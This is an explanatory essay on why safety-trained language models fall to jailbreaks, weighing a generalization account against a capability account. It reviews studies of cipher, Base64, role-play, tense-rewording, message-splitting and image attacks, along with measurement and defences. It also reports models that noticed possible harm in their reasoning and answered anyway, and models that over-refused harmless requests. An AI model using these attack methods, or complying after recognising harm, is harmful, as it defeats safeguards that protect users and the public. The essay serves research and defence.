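# Is jailbreak susceptibility a failure of generalization or a failure of capability?

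## What are the two explanations of jailbreaks, and what does each predict?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a weapon, but give the instructions when the same request is wrapped in a story, a block of code or a cipher. People have shared such tricks since ChatGPT's first release, and researchers still disagree about why they work. One explanation is that the model's safety training failed to generalize. The model learned to refuse requests that look a certain way, and the disguised request looks different. The other explanation is that the model lacks the capability to recognize what the disguised request is for.

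### How a model comes to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build a language model. During pretraining, the model trains for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the task is mostly to predict what comes next. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not consistently help with requests or decline them. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training process rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they dislike. Refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, uses the same methods.

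A model learns to refuse harmful requests from training examples, rather than from a rule that someone writes into it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until it behaves well on the examples. Many internal rules would produce the same refusals on those examples, and they would lead to different behavior only on requests that the examples did not cover.

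Developers also often surround a chatbot's model with separate filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and a blocked request is no evidence of what the model itself learned. This makes recent results harder to interpret. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four flagship models for the research group FAR.AI with undisguised requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's service blocked every request before its model, Claude Fable 5, generated any text. Google's service for Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked nearly all the biological requests and almost none of the others.

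### How researchers score an attack

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal definition of a jailbreak. An attacker wants an answer to a prompt P that the model refuses, so they submit a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the response is on topic for P, and fails if the model refuses. Any other response counts as unclear, including cases where the model does not understand P′. At least one of the paper's attacks got an answer to each of the 32 prompts in a set adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, against models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

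Those models are no longer current, and newer ones vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 attacks from publicly known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 by hand. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found 63 random and 385 handmade ones against Grok 4.5, and 18 random and 231 handmade ones against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't test attacks that adapt to the target by trial and error, so finding no universal jailbreaks doesn't prove that a model is immune.

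Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets a model to answer. The rate is stated for a particular judge and number of attempts, and both affect it more than they appear to.

If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p = 1% and K = 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison, re-examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The higher score was based on the most promising of 392 sampled responses per request, and the lower score on a single response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also gave another benchmark's undisguised harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from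 Meta, and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes outputs more random. This repeated sampling, a jailbreak of sorts, produced at least one response that counted as a success for 83% of the prompts.

The judge, usually another model, introduces its own distortion. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. The expected score is then

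E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose jailbreaks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first model, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The judge's errors cause this difference, since the models are equally safe.

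Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels. It labeled 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those errors were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked every time would score about 76%, just above their threshold for a universal jailbreak. Their counts are therefore more likely too low than too high.

Some of the prompts used to test for jailbreaks may also be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" prompts from one benchmark's political activity category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A model that answers a harmless question has not failed, so its answer supports neither explanation.

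### The two accounts

According to the generalization account, models can recognise harmful requests but learned to refuse only those that resemble the training examples. The core idea comes from Wei and colleagues, who used the term mismatched generalization to describe how a model's other abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not reach. The account is most persuasive when the change to a request does not hide its harm. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that safety-trained models rely in part on whether a request is phrased as a command, even though rephrasing a command as another kind of sentence leaves the harm just as visible. The paper attributes this weakness at least partly to a lack of linguistic variety in post-training data, and more varied safety data reduced it substantially. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*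 (2026) classes jailbreaking as a "failure of invariance", meaning that a request's surface form changes the output even though its intent stays the same.

If a model refuses requests because they resemble harmful training requests, it should also refuse some harmless ones, a mistake called over-refusal. Harmful training requests contain harmless material, such as ordinary events and phrases for asking for help. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) isolated such fragments and found that a model trained on the full requests refused the fragments too. The refusal rate fell as the fragments were rephrased to be less similar to the training requests. A model that had learned to refuse requests because they are harmful would be unlikely to make this mistake.

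The capability account holds that models answer harmful requests because they cannot recognise the harmful intent. It rightly starts from the fact that a request's wording often doesn't reveal harm. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question. An attacker can also remove the clues, supply an innocent reason, or split a harmful project into steps that each look routine. The model then has to infer who is asking and why, which it can't do from a list of forbidden phrases. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) makes this distinction between explicit and implicit risk. Recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, often refuse explicitly harmful requests, but implicit harm has to be inferred from context.

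Hussain, Salahuddin and Papadimitratos (2025) take the account furthest in *Beyond Context*, calling blindness to context the most exploitable weakness of current models. Between July and September 2025, they tested six prompts on ten configurations of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Most of the prompts paired an expression of distress with a factual question whose answer could help someone harm themselves. The models usually offered sympathy and a crisis line along with the requested facts, and configurations that reasoned at length tended to give the facts more precisely. Claude Opus 4.1 was the exception and withheld the facts.

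This support is weaker than it first seems. Most of the questions were ones no model refuses when a tourist asks, so the prompts test judgment about a vulnerable person more than resistance to jailbreaks. In one case, DeepSeek also wrote in its reasoning that the message might conceal an intent to self-harm, then answered anyway. Hussain and colleagues count this as support for their view, arguing that awareness without protective action is not real understanding of intent. But DeepSeek noticed the possible danger, so its failure in this case was not an inability to detect it.

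### What "understanding" covers

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "capability" for three abilities: understanding a request well enough to carry it out, recognizing that it is harmful, and declining it for that reason. A model can carry out a request without recognizing that it is harmful, or recognize the harm and still comply.

A jailbreak that disguises a request succeeds only if the model can decode it, since a model that cannot read a cipher cannot answer a question written in it. But even if the model decoded and understood the request, that does not prove it recognized the harm. A refusal does not prove this either, because a suspicious word can be enough to trigger one.

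Recognition of harm is also hard to observe. Timm and colleagues asked each of their four models to label the test requests as harmful or safe, and the models labelled nearly all of them harmful. But the requests were undisguised, the question told the models to look for harm, and a blocked or refused reply counted as a "harmful" label. The result shows that the models can recognize harm when it is stated plainly, but not whether they recognize it in a disguised request while working on the task.

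Once recognition and action are separate, the question can take the form of a sum. For any set of harmful requests that the model can decode,

P(answer) = P(recognise) × P(answer given recognised) + P(not recognise) × P(answer given not recognised).

This is an identity of probability theory, so it holds whichever account is right. The accounts differ over which product is larger. In an invented example, a model recognises 80 of 100 disguised requests as harmful and answers 40 of those. It misses the other 20 and answers 18 of them. The attack success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, or 58%. In 40 of the 58 failures, the model had recognised the request as harmful.

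The model answers 90% of the requests it misses and 50% of those it recognises. A researcher who reported only that contrast would seem to have strong evidence for the capability account, even though more than two thirds of the failures happened after recognition. Perfect recognition, with no change in how the model behaves after recognising a request, would reduce the number of requests it answers from 58 to 50, while teaching it to decline every request it already recognises would reduce the number to 18.

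Not all of the 40 failures after recognition are failures of generalization, though. A model might recognise harm and have learned to refuse requests of that form, but still answer because its training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. Wei and colleagues also proposed this third explanation, competing objectives. The calculation can separate failures of recognition from other failures, but it cannot determine how many of the others are due to poor generalization and how many to competing objectives.

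### Where the predictions part

| | Generalization account | Capability account |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A change of form alters refusal even when the purpose stays plain | Rewording matters only as far as it hides the purpose |
| Internal activations | A signal of harm persists in answered requests, while the signal for refusal is weak | Answered requests look harmless inside the model |
| Larger models | No automatic gain, and a loss if abilities outgrow refusal training | A gain wherever comprehension improves |
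| Remedies | Refusal training on a wider range of requests | Better comprehension, more reasoning, more context |

Rewording a request is the easiest test to run, but it is also easy to confound. A role-play frame changes the form of a request and also offers an innocent reason for it, so a successful jailbreak could support either explanation. Changing only the grammar makes the result easier to interpret.

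Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes, give more direct evidence. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to test what information the activations contain. They can also look for a harmfulness direction in the space of activations, which tracks whether the request is harmful, and a refusal direction, which tracks whether the model will decline. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises earlier work in which some jailbreaks weakened refusal without reversing the model's judgment of harm, as the generalization account predicts. *HARC* (2026) found that one well-known role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, but an attack that hides requests in code suppressed both signals while the model read the prompt. Each account may be right about different attacks.

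The effect of model size is hard to predict because the three abilities need not grow together. Better decoding exposes a model to disguised requests that a weaker one could not read, though better recognition protects it from some of them. Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve jailbreaks and might make mismatched generalization worse. Even if the capability explanation is right, resistance could improve slowly as models grow. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* compared how much a model's outputs vary with what the user wants and how much they vary with the phrasing. Among five LLaMA and Gemma models, the larger ones typically tracked intent better, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

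An early proposal, Jacob Pfau's *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, sorts the attacks themselves along similar lines. Generalization attacks exploit cases where training never settled what the model should do. For example, training on ordinary questions doesn't settle how to respond to a user who asks for bomb instructions and pleads that someone will kill them otherwise. Cognition attacks exploit the model's internal machinery with odd inputs that combine useful circuits in pathological ways. Pfau expected more ordinary training data to steadily improve defense against generalization attacks, with a less clear effect on cognition attacks. Pfau also expected rewording or filtering the input to help against many cognition attacks but do little against generalization attacks.

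Pfau's "cognition" category differs from the capability account. A strange string of characters may derail a model that can recognise harm perfectly well, and the bomb request is undisguised. Pfau also counts requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, as cognition attacks, whereas Wei and colleagues use them as their main example of mismatched generalization. The type of an attack evidently does not reveal why it works. Finding the cause requires evidence about what the model recognised.

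Developers have to choose a response before the question is settled. The generalization account calls for broader refusal training, while the capability account suggests that general progress will fix part of the problem. If the generalization account is right and developers wait for progress, each new skill a model learns in pretraining gives users another way to write harmful requests that it never learned to refuse. If the capability account is right and developers add more refusal examples instead, a model that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones will learn to refuse by topic and vocabulary, and will turn away people with ordinary questions about chemistry, medicine or computer security.

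## Why would refusal training cover less than a model understands?

Pretraining covers an enormous range of human writing in many languages and formats, while refusal training uses a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. Wei and colleagues argued that this difference in breadth helps explain jailbreaks.

### From narrow examples to narrow refusals

During pretraining, a model learns abilities that nobody set out to teach it, such as reading Base64. Instruction training then teaches it to follow requests, which it also does in formats that the instruction examples probably never used. Refusal training teaches it to make an exception for harmful requests. Mismatched generalization occurs when refusal extends to fewer kinds of requests than instruction-following does, so the model answers some harmful requests as it would any others.

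Codes and ciphers are the most vivid example. Wei and colleagues also listed translation, synonyms for sensitive words, unusual output formats, and harmful requests placed among unrelated ones. Some of these methods leave the harmful part readable, so hiding it can't be why they work.

Many rules fit the same refusal examples, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a dangerous family of them. Let E be any condition that held throughout training, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E is "the request is in ordinary English", a saferous model refuses a harmful request written in English but complies when the same request is written in code. The paper suggests that most jailbreaks can be seen as inputs for which some such E no longer holds. This argument alone doesn't show that refusal training will fail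 in this way, because it applies equally to every rule learned from examples, and models do generalize. The open question is which of the many possible rules their training favors.

The argument from breadth also doesn't explain why instruction following spreads further than refusal, a difference Wei and colleagues observed. Instruction training, like refusal training, uses far fewer examples than pretraining, yet models follow instructions in Base64.

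In their other failure mode, competing objectives, the attacker's prompt puts refusal in conflict with the model's training to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly. This can work even when the input is familiar. One attack tells the model to start its reply with a cheerful opening. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. Another attack tells the model not to use the usual phrases of refusal.

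### Thirty attacks on three models

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, counting the unaltered request as a control, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo in April and May 2023. They used 32 curated requests from the developers' own safety tests. These were hard targets because the developers had used such examples to guide their safety training. The researchers labeled every response by hand because many were encoded or garbled.

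They also had GPT-4 generate a second set of requests and kept the 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked directly. They didn't look at this set until they had finished collecting data, so they could not have tuned their attacks to it.

GPT-4 answered one of the 32 curated requests when asked plainly, and Claude answered none. Most simple attacks worked on a minority of requests, but combinations of attacks worked much better. The strongest combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the curated requests and Claude to answer 81%. On the held-out set, it got answers to 93% of requests from GPT-4 and 87% from Claude.

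An attacker can also try several methods on the same request. With 28 attacks to choose from, Wei and colleagues got both models to answer every curated request. On the held-out set of 317 requests, they ran only the three best attacks, and at least one succeeded on 96% of requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Against GPT-4, the three attacks had success rates of 93%, 86% and 86%. If they had failed independently, all three would have failed on 0.07 × 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.14% of requests, which is less than one of the 317. In fact, all three failed on 4%, or about 13 requests. Some requests were evidently hard to get answered with any of the three attacks, so their content still affected whether GPT-4 refused.

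Wei and colleagues tested whether their attacks worked for the reasons they proposed by changing the part of each prompt that was supposed to matter. GPT-4 answered 22% of the curated requests when told to start with a cheerful opening, and 6% when told to start with a bare greeting. It answered 25% when forbidden to use refusal phrases, and none when those rules were reversed. The counts are small, seven requests against two in the first comparison, but both differences are in the direction that competing objectives predicts.

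Claude's results on role-play prompts fit the generalization account well. Wei and colleagues took four popular jailbreaks from a website where people shared them. Three of the four worked on at least half of the curated requests against GPT-4, but against Claude three never worked and the fourth worked 9% of the time. They cited evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role play. Under two of the four prompts, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question about a mythical creature, so it seems to have learned partly to refuse the format. The training did little against other kinds of attack. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in a recent open model, which scored 0.96 or higher for safety on the style of attack it was trained against and between 0.18 and 0.55 on two others.

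These 2023 attack rates are out of date, but the explanation still holds. The original paper's best evidence for it is a comparison between two generations of OpenAI's models.

### Requests that the weaker model could not read

Wei and colleagues encoded the curated requests in Base64, with and without asking for an encoded reply. The table below gives the percentages of requests that the model answered, refused, or responded to unclearly.

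| Request and reply | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 3 / 97 / 0 | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Encoded request, plain reply | 0 / 53 / 47 | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 |
| Plain request, encoded reply | 0 / 9 / 91 | 6 / 94 / 0 | 3 / 94 / 3 |
| Both encoded | 3 / 6 / 91 | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 |

When both the request and the response were encoded, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one of the 32 harmful requests and gave an unclear response to 91% of them. It also couldn't answer an encoded harmless question, so it probably couldn't use the encoding. GPT-4 answered the harmless question correctly and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests.

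GPT-3.5 was protected here because it lacked an ability that made GPT-4 vulnerable. A simple capability account predicts the opposite, that the model with better comprehension will be safer.

This result doesn't rule out every capability explanation, because GPT-4 may have decoded the requests without recognizing that they were harmful. The middle rows of the table are evidence against that, though not conclusive. When GPT-4 received an encoded request and could reply in plain text, it refused 88% of the time, nearly as often as for plain requests, so it could usually tell that the encoded requests were harmful. Its refusals fell to 66% only when the reply had to be encoded too.

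The format of the reply could matter for several reasons. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 decoded a request about money laundering, wrote it out in English, and then declined. Writing out the request puts it back into the form that refusal training covered, which fits the generalization account, but it also gives the model a chance to work out what the request means, which fits the capability account. Wei and colleagues also connected the reply's format to the attack that dictates how a reply opens, because once a reply has begun in encoded text, that text influences whether a refusal follows. Their main example of mismatched generalization may therefore work partly because of competing objectives.

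A high refusal rate on encoded text is also weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. GPT-3.5 refused 53% of the encoded requests when it could reply in plain text, although it failed the harmless question in the same format. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, investigated this problem in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced letters with look-alike characters in 100 harmful requests and in 100 harmless requests on matching topics. Their measure, the harm gap, is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones:

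Δ = r(harmful) − r(harmless).

In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both. With the same characters, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, so it kept most of its ability to tell them apart. Llama would have looked slightly safer in a test that used only harmful requests.

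Zhang and colleagues also tested unencoded requests inside the instructions that normally introduce an encoding. On two of the four models, those instructions did more to close the gap than the altered characters did. Refusal training can thus fail to generalize in either direction. An unfamiliar form may lead a model to answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and in both cases the response depends on the request's form rather than its content. Wei and colleagues had already included a harmless control, but they used only one question per attack, which was too few to measure a gap.

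None of those four small models could read Base64. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a newer version of the original comparison. Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64, so the researchers left it out of the test. Two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, could decode it, and about 21% and 18% of their responses, respectively, passed the threshold for harmful content. As in the original comparison, being able to read Base64 made harmful answers possible, though only for a minority of requests.

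Refusal partly extends to encoded text in some commercial models. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) asked models to decrypt messages in easy ciphers. Claude decrypted 71% of harmless texts exactly, but only 46% of harmful instructions. Both sets used the same ciphers, so the drop suggests Claude often detected the harm and refused. GPT-4o's drop was only 6 percentage points.

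### Why growth alone might not help

Wei and colleagues doubted that scale alone would help with either failure mode. They traced competing objectives to what developers train for, which a larger model doesn't change. With mismatched generalization, each new ability adds a form of request that refusal training may not cover.

Attackers can also combine disguises. Ten disguises, each of which can be used or left out, make 1,023 possible combinations, and an eleventh roughly doubles that number. Developers can't write refusal examples for all of them, so they depend on refusal generalizing from the examples they do write. The strongest attacks in the paper combined several disguises.

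The paper's results don't show that stronger models are easier to jailbreak overall. The most successful role-play prompt worked on 97% of the curated requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% for GPT-4, and another prompt's success rate fell from 66% to zero. Some attacks stopped working on the stronger model, and others started working. Two or three models from 2023 can't establish a trend in either direction, and later studies have measured many more.

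"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. Human reviewers similarly struggle with text that only a model reads easily, and they struggle more as models learn subtler ways to hide a message. Models can also help write the attacks. In the paper's experiments, Claude came up with Base64 on its own when the researchers asked it to disguise a request in a form it could still read.

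A version of the capability account is plainly right for a separate filter, then, since a weak filter fails because it doesn't understand the prompt. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter that runs materially faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. This is because an attacker can write prompts that the model has time to decipher but the filter doesn't.

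But comprehension isn't enough even for a filter. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, as they processed plain requests, then applied it to disguised ones. When the disguise was invisible characters between the letters, the probe detected harmful content in 8 of every 100 prompts that Llama Guard 3 passed as safe and 7 of every 100 that WildGuard passed. On real ciphers, the probe couldn't establish whether the filters had decoded anything. The usual success rates don't distinguish filters that miss harmful content, which need better comprehension, from filters that register it and still pass it, which need a better decision rule.

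Unlike a separate filter, a model that does its own refusing decides whether to refuse with the same network that decodes the request, so it may already have the understanding it needs. Parity in this case means connecting refusal to the model's existing abilities.

### A model small enough to inspect

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the models' weights or training data, so the researchers could not check which requests the refusal examples covered. They mainly tested their two hypotheses by designing attacks based on them and seeing whether the attacks worked. The successful attacks show that the hypotheses are useful for finding jailbreaks, but an attack can work for a different reason than the one behind its design. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described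 the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, got around the problem by building a miniature version in which they controlled all the data. They treated each request as a task (the operator) applied to a subject (the operand). Whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are fine.

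In the miniature, the operands were strings of 15 to 25 symbols generated by an artificial grammar, and the operators were 12 symbols that each specified a way to convert the string. The researchers trained a transformer with about three million parameters to carry out the conversions. They then labeled some combinations of operator and operand unsafe and trained the model to respond to those with one fixed symbol that stood for a refusal.

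To imitate mismatched generalization, Jain and colleagues left two of the 12 operators out of refusal training. Each of the two performed the same conversion as one of the other ten but had a different symbol. The model had learned what both symbols in each pair meant but had learned to refuse only one of them, much as a chatbot might learn to refuse requests in English but not in Kannada.

The researchers tried three methods of refusal training at two learning rates each. In all six cases, the model gave the refusal symbol with at least 99.6% accuracy on ordinary unsafe requests. But when an unsafe request used one of the operators omitted from refusal training, the model carried it out with 92% to 100% accuracy. Because the researchers chose which operators to omit, we know that the omission caused these failures to refuse.

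The researchers then looked at how the refusals worked. For each request x they took the model's activations a(x) and compared their distance from the average unsafe request, μ_U, with their distance from the average safe one, μ_S:

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖.

A positive value means the request lies closer to the safe average. After refusal training, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers. To find out what caused this separation, Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before refusal training from the weights after it. The difference, ΔW, was a small addition that left the original network mostly unchanged. It responded strongly to unsafe requests and hardly at all to safe ones, and it pushed activations in directions that the original weights had barely used.

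ΔW had little effect on successful jailbreaks, whose activations lay close to those of safe requests. The closer an attack brought a request to the safe cluster, the more often it worked. But ΔW did have some effect beyond its training examples. When the researchers added more than the full ΔW to the original weights, a model with one of the weaker forms of refusal training resisted jailbreaks better and still handled safe requests well.

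The miniature can't test the capability account's prediction that answered requests look harmless inside the model, although the result seems to favor that account at first. Its model had no concept of harm before refusal training, because "unsafe" was only a label that the researchers attached to certain combinations. A commercial language model was pretrained on text about bombs, poisons and fraud, and may represent a request as harmful whether or not the refusal switch responds. The experiment shows that narrow refusal examples can produce jailbreaks by themselves, but not whether a model with prior knowledge of harm still represents the requests it answers as harmful.

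Jain and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions. The chat versions separated safe and unsafe instructions into clusters, but the pretrained Llama-2 did not. Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training but no safety training, so the weight changes they measured in Llama-2 mix the effects of both.

### Whether safe behavior is harder to learn

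The miniature also doesn't explain why instruction following should spread further than refusal, since its designers decided in advance which operators refusal training would omit. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) argues that the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the merely effective way does, and that complicated relationships are harder to generalize from examples. This reason is separate from the breadth of the training data.

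Their mathematical case concerns controllers, rules that steer a physical system toward a goal. They compared the best controller for each goal with the best "safe" controller, one that also withstands worst-case disturbances. The comparison was of how sharply each kind of controller can change when the goal changes slightly, a quantity called the Lipschitz constant. A mapping with a high constant is generally harder to learn from a limited number of examples. Under certain conditions, the constant for the safe controllers is at least a fixed multiple of the constant for the others. That multiple can be arbitrarily large, but in some cases it is below one, and the theorem then doesn't establish that the safe controllers have the higher constant. In the simulations, the safe controllers consistently had the higher constant.

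Slutzky and colleagues also trained two copies of a small Llama model to operate customer-management software by imitating GPT-5.2. One copy imitated GPT-5.2 with safety requirements in its instructions, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and the other imitated it without them. The two copies had similar error scores on the training tasks, 16.5 and 15.8. On new tasks, the ordinary copy's error rose only to 16.9, while the safe copy's rose to 25.9. Both copies trained on an equally broad set of tasks, so narrower safety training can't explain the difference.

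If this carries over to refusal, adding more varied examples will help less than Wei and colleagues' argument implies. But that is a big extrapolation, because these agents had to perform a task well while taking precautions, whereas a model that refuses a harmful request only has to decline.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Researchers trained an agent to respect limits on its permissions in tasks where breaking them gave it an advantage. On 24 new tasks, the agent broke the limits less often, even when the permission was reworded. The restraint also carried over from a single overall allowance to separate allowances for each account, and when the permission was widened, the agent used the wider permission. This doesn't contradict the customer-management result, because the agent faced new versions of a familiar kind of task. Many jailbreaks are similar,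 since they change the wording of a request but not the task. However, nobody chose the new wordings in this experiment to make the agent fail, as someone writing a jailbreak would.

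## Does changing only the wording of a request change whether it is refused?

Rewording a request often changes whether it is refused, and sometimes a change of tense is enough. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each one into a question about the past, so that a request for instructions became a question about how people used to do the same thing. They tried up to 20 rewrites of each request on each model. As a control, they repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model gave at least one harmful reply, as judged by GPT-4.

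| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 11 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 59 | 74 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 56 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 61 | 88 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are historical. They also depend on the judge and the number of attempts. With Llama-3 70B as a second judge, the rate for past-tense requests was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude. But the rate for direct requests was at most 1% for both models under either judge, and GPT-4o answered 57% of the past-tense requests on the first attempt.

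The future tense worked less well than the past tense on every model, which suggests that not just any unfamiliar wording is enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the refusal examples may have included more requests about future or hypothetical events, which would fit the generalization account. Alternatively, they suggest that the models may treat questions about the past as more innocent, which would be a judgment about intent, though perhaps a poor one.

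The attack almost always worked on requests about hacking and fraud, but less often on requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the latter contain more telltale words, which are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer, gave some direct evidence that they recognized the possible harm. In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. However, many of the replies were too general to help an attacker much, so the success rate for o1-preview probably overstates the danger.

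### Adding the past tense to refusal training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the mix, and to zero when they made up 5%.

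A few hundred refusals can't have taught the model much about weapons or fraud, and the test requests were new to it. It probably already had the knowledge to recognise them, as the generalization account says. But it might instead have become more likely to refuse requests in general. To check, the researchers gave it 100 harmless requests on matching topics. The original model refused 3% of these. The rate rose to 6% when refusals made up 2% of the training mix, 22% when they made up 5%, and 61% when they made up 30%.

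The smallest amount of training blocked 50 more of every 100 harmful requests and only 3 more of every 100 harmless ones, so the model was mostly telling them apart. Increasing the amount from 2% to 5% blocked another 24 of every 100 harmful requests but also another 16 of every 100 harmless ones, a much worse trade-off.

The paper doesn't mention putting the harmless requests into the past tense, though. A model that had learned to refuse every question about how people used to do alarming things could still have done well on this check. Ordinary history questions would have been a better test.

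### The same content in a different structure

A change of tense alters a request's meaning slightly. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, looked for changes that leave the meaning alone, such as translating a request or spreading it over several messages. Let M be a transformation of this kind. A model's safety generalizes over M if, for every request x,

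safe response to x ⇔ safe response to M(x).

The researchers disguised 4,136 harmful instructions with a simple word-substitution cipher and gave them to GPT, Claude 3 and Llama 3 models, either in one message or split across several. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several, but some requests succeeded in only one version. Among the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only in a single message. A model's replies vary from run to run, so some of these mismatches are due to chance, but chance alone would produce about as many in each direction.

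They also presented 500 harmful instructions in three formats: as plain text, as a picture of the text, and as several pictures that each held a piece of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1% of the requests in plain text, almost none as a single picture, and 25% as several pictures. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 3%, 72% and 30% respectively. The most effective format differed between the two models, and a developer who had fixed one format would have learned little about the others.

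None of these formats suggests an innocent reason for the request, so these results support the generalization account more strongly than the past-tense experiment does. However, splitting a request could still make its purpose harder to recognize.

Broomfield and colleagues proposed a defense in which GPT-4o first rewrote each input as a plain English instruction. If GPT-4o refused the plain version, the system blocked the original. Against the two kinds of image attack that had worked best on GPT-4o, this cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose only from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the refusing, so it could work out what most of the disguised requests meant and would refuse them once they were in a familiar form.

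A defender of the capability account can reply that GPT-4o was told to look for the "core intent" in a separate rewriting step, and might not recognise that intent when it answers in a single step. Tests that first measure whether a model can recover the intent address this objection more directly.

### Across languages

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it curious that refusal training fails to generalize across tenses, even though earlier studies had found that it generalizes from English to other languages. They guessed that a model represents the same idea similarly in every language but has to represent the past and the present differently.

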